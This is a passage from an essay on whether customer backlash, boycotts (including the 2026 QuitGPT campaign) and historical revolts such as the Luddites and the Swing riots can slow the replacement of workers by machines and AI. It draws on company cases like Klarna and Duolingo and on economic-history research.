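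Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that any mass layoff breaks this contract. But according to the same article, people tend to see automating a plant as inevitable, or at least excusable, and offshoring as a deliberate choice of profit over people. The phone company would therefore probably cause less anger by replacing 2,000 agents with software than by replacing them with 2,000 agents abroad, even though the agents at home lose their jobs either way. A company that plans to do some of each also has a reason to talk mainly about the software.

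The finding is a comparison, so people may still care about automation. Their sense that it is inevitable could also change. If people came to believe that particular executives had chosen AI layoffs, they might react as they do to offshoring, which fits Jedlička's point about blame.

### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a firm that relied too heavily on AI and had to reverse course. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations took two minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

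Klarna reversed course in May 2025, when its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had paid too much attention to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers would always be able to reach a human. The change was small. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported two new freelance agents and a pilot scheme with flexible hours. Klarna's policy was still not to replace employees who left, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first".

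Klarna claimed that by that November the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (GPA, 2025, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*). *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reported that total staff fell from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000 in early 2026, and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Revenue per employee reached nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, four times the 2022 level, according to Klarna's results (2026).

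Klarna's accounts show no sign of customers leaving. For the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active users, 7% more than a year earlier, and revenue of $1,009 million, up 12%. It might have grown faster with more human agents, and people who use Klarna to buy shoes in instalments may never need to contact it. Still, the company shrank its staff by more than half and kept gaining customers, so its case is poor evidence that customers stop automation.

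Siemiatkowski does not plan layoffs. About 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year, and the company replaces few of them. A call centre that lost agents at that rate and hired nobody would shrink by half in about three years. If mass layoffs hurt sales partly because companies announce them, shrinking this way could avoid that loss, since it gives customers no single event to get angry about.

Other companies have backed away from AI because it did the job badly. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that Ford, like Klarna, rehired workers when AI fell short. McDonald's gave up on AI at its drive-throughs after a three-year trial. Ivanova reports that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. In an IBM survey that Ivanova cites, only a quarter of AI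 projects had delivered the promised return. Yet 64% of the chief executives surveyed said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits.

A reversal of this kind lasts only as long as the fault that caused it. McDonald's customers wanted their orders taken correctly, and nothing suggests that they would refuse to order from a machine that did so. Klarna's promise that a human will always be available may last longer, since a small team can keep it. But that promise would reshape Klarna's automation rather than halt it, and Klarna could withdraw it at any time unless the law required it.

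### Duolingo's angry users

The complaint against Duolingo, the language-learning app, was more about principle. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo saying the company would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users protested on social media, and many said they were deleting the app. Some thought the lessons would get worse, but many simply objected to replacing people with AI.

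Von Ahn soon said he did not see AI as replacing Duolingo's employees. That August he told investors the backlash had held growth in daily users to 40%, the bottom of the range the company had forecast. The protest may have slowed growth by a few percentage points, but the company was still expanding very quickly.

By the third quarter of 2026 Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users, 29% more than a year earlier. Revenue was up 13.7% to $309 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). User growth had sped up for two quarters in a row but was still slower than in mid-2025. The backlash could have contributed to the slowdown, but so could the difficulty of growing 40% a year from a much larger base. Von Ahn credits the recent improvement to better teaching and a focus on gaining users. At most, the protest changed how the company talked about AI and slowed its growth a little.

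The users who complained and stayed may have been sincere. Someone can want Duolingo to employ people and also know that deleting the app would end their own lessons without getting any contractors rehired. People pay for things they object to partly because each of them is acting alone, a problem that organised boycotts try to solve. The buyers in the games experiment were in a similar position, except that they had no company to be angry with and their choice took a minute.

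### Why AI music gets so few plays

Music looks at first like the clearest case of consumers rejecting AI. The streaming service Deezer says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks make up only 1 to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically generated by programs that play tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are still fraudulent, real people playing AI tracks account for about 0.3% of all streams.

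But comparing uploads with streams is a misleading way to measure taste, because uploads are all new, while streams are spread over decades of recorded music and go mostly to artists whom listeners already know. A new song by an unknown human also gets very few plays. And someone who uploads thousands of AI tracks to collect fraudulent royalties does not need any of them to be good. A fairer test of taste would compare AI tracks with human tracks by equally unknown artists, uploaded on the same day and recommended equally often.

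Deezer makes the last condition impossible because it labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and listeners can't reject songs they never hear. The low share of streams therefore depends on at least three things: what listeners like, what Deezer lets them come across, and how much junk people upload. The share of users who switch on the new filter would measure dislike better, although it would still miss people who dislike AI music but never open the settings.

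Deezer's policy shows that a company can hold back an automated product with little effort from its customers. Listeners get mostly human music by default, and they do not have to check who made each song or give up anything they wanted. But the policy depends on Deezer continuing to think it is good for business. A rival could recommend AI tracks freely, and if listeners liked them as much as the buyers in the experiment liked the AI's games, Deezer would be under pressure to do the same.

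## Can organised boycotts change what AI companies do?

An organised boycott tries to give customers more influence than they have alone, by getting many of them to stop buying at once and telling the company why. But each customer still decides alone whether to join. In *The Boycott Puzzle*, John and Klein (2003) point out two reasons not to: one customer's purchases are too small to matter to the firm, and a customer who keeps buying benefits from any victory as much as the people who gave something up.

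Closing the call centre stays profitable for the phone company unless 300,000 customers leave. Suppose switching would take one customer $50 worth of time and trouble, and having the human agents back would be worth $100 to her. If she cares only about the result, she should switch only if there is a better than even chance that her departure will be the one that changes the company's decision, and the real chance is close to zero.

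People do join boycotts, so many of them must care about more than the result. *Why we Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) surveyed consumers during a boycott of a multinational that had closed factories, which is about the closest case to a boycott over automation in the older research. People who found the closures outrageous or wanted to make a difference were more likely to take part, though only a minority of consumers joined.

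### What boycotts have won

The best evidence on when companies give in comes from Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University. His paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded. King himself later put the rate at 25%, in the slides for *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021). Both rates cover only boycotts that made a national newspaper, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

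Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had already declined. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports King's view that coverage matters more than how many people sign a petition or stop buying, and that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. Shoppers tend to buy out of habit, and some of the loudest boycotters were never customers. King's example is animal-rights activists boycotting KFC.

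Investors react to boycotts, but only slightly. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 boycotts aimed at 189 corporate targets and compared each company's share price with the price its past behaviour would predict. Over the day of the announcement and the day after, the average shortfall was 0.46%. If the phone company were worth $5 billion, that would be $23 million, less than half of what its AI system saves in a year. Continued coverage lowered share prices further, as each earlier article worsened the reaction to the next by roughly two thirds of a percentage point. But most boycotts faded quickly, and the average target got fewer than one further article in the six months after the first report.

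A few companies with strong reputations and spare cash may have gained at first from being boycotted. King suggests that a boycott can draw investors' attention to cost-saving labour practices that shareholders welcome but activists dislike. A boycott over automation would risk having this effect, because it would publicise the savings.

A boycott's chances also depend on what it demands. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist, and Toyota pulled the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. That was a real victory, but no part of Toyota's business depended on the advertisement, whereas keeping 2,000 agents would cost the phone company $60 million a year. Companies also have a cheaper option than conceding. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted firms publicise their good works to protect their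 image, without even mentioning the complaint. A retraining fund for former agents would serve this purpose for the phone company.

### When sales do fall

Some campaigns do drive customers away. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used records from a payment card company that cover about 20% of US consumption. They collected 116 cases of firms taking sides on a controversial social issue and inferred cardholders' views from their donations. They used each firm's past sales, and those of thousands of other firms, to estimate what it would have sold otherwise. In the month after a widely known stance, donors who opposed it spent 12% less at the firm, and a year later the difference was smaller but had not disappeared.

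If a quarter of the phone company's business came from people who reacted as strongly as those donors, and nobody else reacted, the company would lose 3% of its business, the point at which automating stops paying. This assumption is optimistic, because people who donate to causes care more than most and the effect fades. Even so, a boycott over automation could work with far fewer than half of customers taking part.

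The firms that Conway and Boxell studied usually gained revenue, because donors who agreed with the stance spent 19% more. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard of raised revenue by an average of 3% in the following month. Sales also rose at the food company Goya after its chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% while calls for a boycott dominated the press and social media, but the gain disappeared within three weeks. The paper found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties.

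A boycott over automation has better prospects than one over politics in one respect, because fewer people will buy from the company to show support for what it did. Hardly anyone will take out a phone contract because they approve of a call centre closing. But the company can replace the customers it loses by cutting prices, and the savings from automation help pay for the cuts.

The most successful boycott of recent years was the 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which followed the beer's promotion with a transgender creator. The blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) describes a study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen that tracked US households' purchases before and after the boycott began. Of 34,470 households that bought alcohol, 585 regularly bought Bud Light. Those households cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37%, or about 160 ounces a month,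 compared with similar households that mostly drank other beers. They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beer, replacing about half of what they gave up.

Few products are easier to boycott than Bud Light. Other light beers taste much the same and sit on the same shelf, and people often drink beer with friends, who can see the brand. After the boycott began, bars and shops gave some of Bud Light's space to rivals, which made it harder to find even for people who had no objection to it.

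### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, began in January 2026. Its organisers first objected to political donations. Public records had shown that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. The organisers also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge early on, saying they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions or would do so.

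The numbers then grew very fast, partly because the campaign counted more kinds of action. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported in February that tens of thousands had signed up to cancel subscriptions, while the campaign's site claimed that 700,000 users had committed to the boycott. By early March the claimed total was 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this included anyone who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. The total could therefore include people who shared a post but still used ChatGPT.

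Much of the March growth came from a dispute about weapons. Anthropic, the rival company that makes the chatbot Claude, had asked the Pentagon for legal guarantees that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included technical safeguards against abuse, but many people did not believe this, and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3.

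Users responded at once. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and one-star reviews by 775%, while Claude went from outside the top 100 to first place in Apple's US App Store. The percentages look large partly because they compare a few days with an ordinary day, when few people uninstall anything.

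The organisers' estimate of cancelled subscriptions is more useful. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, they said that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition, and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Nobody has checked the cancellation figure. If it is right and each subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that Alberto says it was aiming for in 2026.

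Meanwhile, OpenAI kept growing. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the March protests. At the end of September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, though that total may cover more than ChatGPT. Even if all 4.5 million supporters, the campaign's broadest count, had quit for good, they would amount to less than 0.4% of that total. The reported increase since March was more than 60 times the number of supporters.

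ChatGPT lost market share, but much of the loss came before the boycott. Alberto notes that its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok gained. Claude's jump in the week of the Pentagon deal looks like an effect of the protest, but ChatGPT's longer decline seems to be the result of ordinary competition.

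### What OpenAI changed

The organisers say that Altman told staff the way he had handled the Pentagon deal was a mistake, but the contract itself survived. Its wording was still in dispute in September, when *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked for an AI that would rarely refuse a request. By October, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). One of the world's largest buyers of technology had thus punished Anthropic for the same limits on military use that some consumers rewarded.

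QuitGPT tested whether consumers can punish one AI firm for its politics. It did not try to reduce the use of AI to replace workers, so we would have learned little about automation even if it had completely succeeded. The campaign describes its organisers as democracy activists who fear that AI companies are helping authoritarianism in the United States. It recommends open-source models to people who need a chatbot, and says that even Claude or Gemini would be better than ChatGPT. A company that takes this advice can still replace the same number of call-centre agents with a different supplier's model.

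### The case for narrow, easy boycotts

The historian Rutger Bregman is the best-known advocate of QuitGPT. In his Guardian article *Quit ChatGPT*, Bregman (2026) argues that the great boycotts worked because taking part was as easy as buying a different coffee or beer. His examples include the 1977 Nestlé boycott and the Bud Light boycott, which were "narrow and easy", with a clear target and good alternatives. ChatGPT seemed to fit, since cancelling takes seconds and several rivals are about as good. OpenAI was also losing money, and Bregman thought a small push might speed up its decline.

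If people give up almost nothing by leaving, they don't need to believe that their own departure will be decisive. This is a sensible answer to John and Klein's puzzle, and the research on Bud Light also supports it, as far as one case can.

TechRadar doubts that leaving ChatGPT is as easy as changing beers, because people have built it into their work and private lives. Alberto objects that a boycott would need too many people. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of 20 people settled on a shared convention, which a committed minority then tried to change. Minorities of less than a quarter failed, while a quarter was enough to convert the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in March would have been 225 million people. Alberto admits that the threshold for abandoning a product may be lower than for changing a social norm. A quarter is too high a threshold in any case,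 because a boycott can change a company's decision without destroying the company. At the phone company, 3% of customers would be enough.

At least one major boycott succeeded even though taking part was hard. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's segregated buses for just over a year from 1955, and walked, cycled or shared cars instead. They were well organised, and NewsOne recounts that their campaign led to a Supreme Court decision that segregated buses were unconstitutional. They protested as well as refusing to ride, and the ruling meant they did not have to keep up the boycott forever.

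An easy boycott is poorly suited to automation, mainly because it needs a good alternative, and there is none once every phone company has closed its call centre. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls on the public to boycott the whole technology until its makers can show that it is trustworthy. Although he worries more about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens than about jobs, a boycott this broad would at least cover automation. But people would have to give up every chatbot at once, so the boycott would lack the ease that Bregman's argument depends on.

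### Products that people would rather nobody had

Refusing a product can be much harder alone than as a group. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students, using real money. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked students to value a deactivation that also included the other students at their university.

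In the 2023 version of the paper, the average answers were:

| | To leave alone | For everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Students asked for $59 | Students offered $28 |
| Instagram | Students asked for $47 | Students offered $10 |

The average student wanted $59 to quit TikTok while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, quit. These answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes, plans and gossip that the others still share, and there is less to miss if everybody leaves. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. The first answer alone would suggest that TikTok made students better off.

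Nobody has run this experiment on AI, and giving up an app for four weeks is minor compared with risking a career. But some people face similar pressure to use AI. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who feels she has to learn to use AI to stay competitive in the job market, even where it conflicts with her ethics. If she refuses and other applicants don't, she may lose the job and AI will spread just as fast, but she might well vote for a rule that applied to all of them.

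A billion people using AI every week therefore shows that each of them prefers to use it given that the others do, but not that they would choose a world in which AI does so much. Nor does it show that they are trapped, since many plainly find AI useful whether or not others use it. A trap would make a boycott harder to start, because the worse it is to be the only one without a product, the harder it is to persuade the first people to leave.

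### Automation that buyers never see

All of these campaigns concerned named products, but most automation is unnamed. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that people can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps but cannot avoid AI altogether, because it already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. AI is even harder to see in supply chains. A dairy might use it to plan deliveries, a supermarket to set prices, and an agency to design the yoghurt pot. Europeans who refused genetically modified food could check the label, but none of these uses would appear on one, so a shopper who objected would have to investigate each firm behind every item in the basket.

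Even customers who know about the automation usually have no dealings with the company that sells it, because employers buy the software that replaces workers. Suppose the phone company pays its AI supplier by the call, for a total of $20 million a year. If 300,000 customers leave in protest, the phone company loses $60 million in profit. Its calls fall by about 3%, so the supplier loses $600,000. The boycott seriously hurts the supplier only if the phone company gives in and cancels the contract, and even then the supplier may have hundreds of other clients whose customers have never complained.

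Business customers can hurt an AI company far more than households can, and they do switch. Alberto reports that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on language models fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%. But a business that buys AI to save labour will usually switch to whichever model saves more of it, which pushes AI companies to automate better.

Campaigners would therefore do best to target firms that deal with the public, such as phone companies, and make a specific demand, such as a guarantee that callers can reach a person. These firms have reputations to protect, and King finds that the most successful boycotts typically concentrate on a single well-known company. The first phone company to dismiss all its agents might well make the national news, but coverage would probably fade by the time a fourth did so. King has suggested that companies facing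 a boycott may do better to wait until the press moves on.

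## Did earlier revolts stop machines that replaced workers?

Workers who object to a machine can stop buying what it makes, but they can also break it or refuse to work beside it. English workers broke machines on a large scale between 1811 and 1830, first in textiles and then on farms. A century later, American musicians who had lost their jobs to sound films asked cinema audiences to take their side.

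| | Luddites, 1811–16 | Swing rioters, 1830–32 | US musicians' union, from 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resisted | Textile workers, many of them skilled | Farm labourers and village craftsmen | Cinema musicians |
| Their power | Wrecking machines, with their neighbours' support | Wrecking machines and burning farm property | Newspaper advertisements |
| State response | Troops and a death penalty for frame-breaking | Troops, mass trials and transportation to Australia | Very little |
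| The machines | Spread after local delays | Came back slowly | Replaced the orchestras |

### The Luddites

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice who smashed his knitting frame with a hammer. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes three separate disputes that shared the name. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers had worked on frames for generations and objected to falling pay and to wide frames that made cheap, inferior stockings. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced shearing frames that would eliminate their trade. In and around Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

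The Nottinghamshire knitters won a concession at first. In March 1811 they broke 50 frames in one village, and two weeks later the merchants who controlled the trade recommended a return to the old rates for properly made stockings. The agreement held over the summer and then collapsed. A second one failed that winter because many merchants ignored it. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, one firm similarly gains by staying out of an agreement that the other four follow. The knitters then asked Parliament for a law that would bind every merchant, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812.

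By then the government had chosen force. A law of March 1812 raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation to death. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites greatly outnumbered the army that Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

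The Luddites failed despite having plenty of sympathy. Nottingham's town clerk complained that he could hardly find anyone in the trade who was not "heart and soul" behind them, and a £2,000 reward fund achieved nothing. So people had noticed the harm, disliked it and acted together, which satisfies the first two of the optimist's five premises. But few of them could vote, and Parliament cared more about protecting property.

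Machine-breaking delayed the machines in some places. Cloth workers in Wiltshire rioted in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition cited by Hobsbawm, the town of Trowbridge had no finishing machines during the war but was now getting more every day. The power loom was harder to delay. The factories around Manchester had about 2,000 steam looms in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, according to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook. By 1850 Britain had 250,000 cotton power looms (Spartacus Educational, *Power Loom*).

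Hobsbawm also argues that resistance tended to come too late because employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful, so few people objected strongly. By the time trade turned bad, employers had trained new workers to run the machines. The old workers could still smash things but could no longer stop production by walking out, which was an early form of lock-in. Many employers had not wanted the machines either, but bought them for fear that a rival with machines would bankrupt them.

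### The Swing riots

The rioters of 1830 were less skilled and less organised than the Luddites, but more successful. They were mostly farm labourers in southern and eastern England, and they signed their threatening letters in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered threshing machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much.

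Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, added machines recorded in farming surveys, and matched both to a list of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found at least one machine and 13.6% in parishes where they found none.

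This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other local grievance may have accompanied both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil, which affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no other connection with unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had about half as many machines as parishes without clay. They had been equally prone to riots before 1830, but had far fewer when the riots came.

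One extra recorded machine led to an estimated 6.5 more riots, which is implausibly large when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably so high mostly because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect, and the conclusion that machines caused unrest does not depend on the exact number.

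The government again sent troops, and special courts passed 252 death sentences. Randall's review of later research, *Captain Swing* (2009), gives the final toll as 19 executions and 481 people transported to Australia. He also quotes Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose 1969 book is the classic history of the riots: "The threshing machines did not return on the old scale." They considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

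An earlier draft of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The abstract of the published version omits that result, so it is only weak statistical evidence that the riots held back machines. Farmers eventually mechanised threshing with steam engines, from the 1840s onwards.

The weakest group did best, perhaps partly because farmers had less reason to resist. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can separate what the rioters achieved from what farmers were glad to concede. Some farmers left their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. Farmers also paid the local tax that supported the unemployed, so a farmer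 who replaced his threshers with a machine might have to help feed them all winter. The phone company leaves that cost to others. For the farmer, it made the saving from a machine so small that a moderate threat could cancel it.

The labourers gained little beyond the delay, and their wage increases soon disappeared. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that connects the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote less than two years after rioters broke the first machine. But the new voters were mostly middle-class men, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

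### The musicians who appealed to the audience

Cinemas in the 1920s employed musicians to accompany silent films. After *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, films could carry their own music, and cinemas began to dismiss their orchestras. The trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) reported that 5,000 musicians had lost their jobs. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, estimated 10,000 in Time's *Weber v. Robots*.

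The union decided to spend about $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, or $9 million in 2025 money according to Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*. The money came from a fund it had collected over 18 months from its 30,000 theatre musicians. In the advertisements, the union showed a robot mangling a harp or grinding up instruments, and asked the public to insist on live music. From 1930 the advertisements included a form for joining a new Music Defense League. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) quotes one from March 1930 in which the union claimed that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days.

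If that count is right, about one American in 70 had signed up, which would be a large number for any consumer campaign. But it had no visible effect. The orchestras did not come back, and people kept watching sound films. Members only had to send in a form. They did not have to avoid cinemas that used recorded music, which would have meant giving up the talking pictures they loved. Black Gate concludes that Americans liked to support the underdog so long as it did not affect them, and calculates that the union could have given each of the 5,000 dismissed musicians $100 with the money it spent on the campaign.

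Musicians were not united either. A 1930 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes Hollywood players, who earned good money recording film music, as lukewarm about the campaign.

The union did better when it stopped appealing to the public. In 1937, after it threatened a strike, about half of the networks' affiliate stations agreed to spend an extra $1.5 million a year on live musicians, according to Elijah Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*. That annual sum was three times the total cost of the advertising campaign. Broadcasting (1950) reports that the union's Chicago branch forbade its members to make records without special permission. In 1942 the national union stopped nearly all recording, and within about two years the major record companies had agreed to pay a royalty on every disc into a fund for live performances.

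Those victories depended on a few people controlling a step that the technology could not avoid. Every record needed musicians, and most of the good musicians belonged to the union. Dockworkers and Hollywood writers have since used similar leverage. Even at its strongest, the musicians' union won compensation and some protected jobs but did not stop recorded music from spreading. A union has no such leverage over a company that can generate music without hiring musicians.

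### Why rulers stopped blocking machines

English governments had once given workers the kind of protection the Luddites wanted. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked machines that replaced workers, because they gained little from the machines and feared unrest among jobless craftsmen. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the first knitting frame because it would turn her subjects into beggars. Frey calls this a trap because blocking the machines kept the peace but also kept people poor.

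Frey gives two main reasons why the British government came to protect the machines. Merchants and manufacturers gained influence over Parliament, and competition between states made the government fear falling behind foreign rivals more than it feared its own craftsmen.

The change was gradual. Hobsbawm dates it to the revolution of 1640–60 but finds the government still fairly neutral in the weavers' riots of 1726–27. The government advised the weavers to petition, and Parliament approved a settlement that gave them most of what they wanted. By 1806 the government was no longer neutral. A Tudor law still banned gig mills, which were machines for finishing cloth, and workers asked Parliament to enforce it. According to the history *The Industrial Revolution*, a parliamentary committee lost interest in the ban once satisfied that the machines did not damage the cloth. Parliament repealed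 the old protections in 1809, two years before the Luddite movement began.

Frey's account explains the three cases better than differences in anger or courage do. Riots worked fairly well while the state was neutral, and poorly once it sided with employers. Even in 1830, rioters did best where local magistrates and farmers partly sympathized with them. A government that sees AI as a race against other countries has much the same motive to side with employers as the British government had in 1812.

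### Engels' pause

The machines eventually made British workers much better off, but it took a long time. Friedrich Engels described the misery of the factory towns in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares what the average worker produced with what wages could buy:

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
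| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen finds that real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830. He estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share doubled. Labour's share did not return to its earlier level until about 1900.

Averages also obscure what happened to the workers whom the machines replaced. In Bolton, a handloom weaver might have earned six shillings a day in 1792, but by 1826 was earning less than that in a week. After weavers rioted that year, some Lancashire manufacturers tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government would not enforce it.

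Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of Allen's account. He estimates that output per worker grew by about 39% from 1780 to 1840, and points out that Allen's own price index gives an 18% rise in wages, not 12%. Two other estimates put wage growth at 35% and 46.5%, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

His more important objection concerns prices. Suppose a mill pays the same wage as before while the price of its cloth halves. The wage is then worth twice as much cloth, but it buys the worker no more bread. One should compare wages with the prices of what the country produces to find labour's share of income, and with the prices of what workers buy to find their living standards. The price of cotton goods fell much faster than the cost of living during this period. Using better data on output prices, Crafts finds that labour's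 share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen's figures show it falling to 44.4%.

So the evidence that profits grew at the expense of wages is weaker than many writers on AI assume, but there is stronger evidence that living standards improved slowly. Even Crafts estimates that they rose by only 11.6% in the fifty years to 1820. This would not have seemed good to a weaver in Bolton, but Crafts regards it as a fairly good result because the population was growing so fast that wages would have fallen by about a quarter under earlier conditions.

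### How long protection took

Parliament did eventually protect industrial workers, and later gave them the vote. The main steps were:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1809 | Repealed the old restrictions on machinery in the woollen trade |
| 1819 | Banned children under nine from cotton mills, but appointed no inspectors |
| 1824 | Repealed its ban on trade unions |
| 1832 | Gave the vote to more middle-class men |
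| 1833 | Limited children's hours in textile mills and created four inspectors |
| 1847 | Limited women and under-18s in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Gave the vote to many working men in towns |
| 1871 | Gave trade unions firm legal status |
| 1884 | Gave the vote to many working men in the countryside |
| 1918 | Gave the vote to nearly all men, and to most women over 30 |

A Yorkshire cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 46 when the first inspectors were appointed, 60 when the ten-hour law passed and 80 when working men in towns got the vote. None of these measures would have given him back his trade. The Factory Acts, which regulated hours and child labour, protected people who worked alongside the machines, above all children, but did nothing for the adults whom the machines had replaced.

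The Factory Acts are one of the main examples in the best-known theory of how societies respond to markets, Karl Polanyi's "double movement". In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi, an economic historian, argued that markets expand into areas of life that custom or law used to govern, including work, and people from many classes then push for protection. He thought this reaction was largely spontaneous, because treating human beings as goods to buy and sell does damage that no society can stand for long.

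The British record supports the idea that harm from automation provokes a reaction, but not that the reaction comes early or helps the people who were hurt first. It therefore gives only partial support to an optimist about AI who takes it as a general law that protection follows harm. The state's first move was to repeal the woollen workers' protections, in 1809. Polanyi thought England had no competitive labour market until the poor law of 1834, and by that dating, the factory laws came almost immediately. But a worker who loses his job to a machine suffers from that day, whether or not the labour market is fully competitive.

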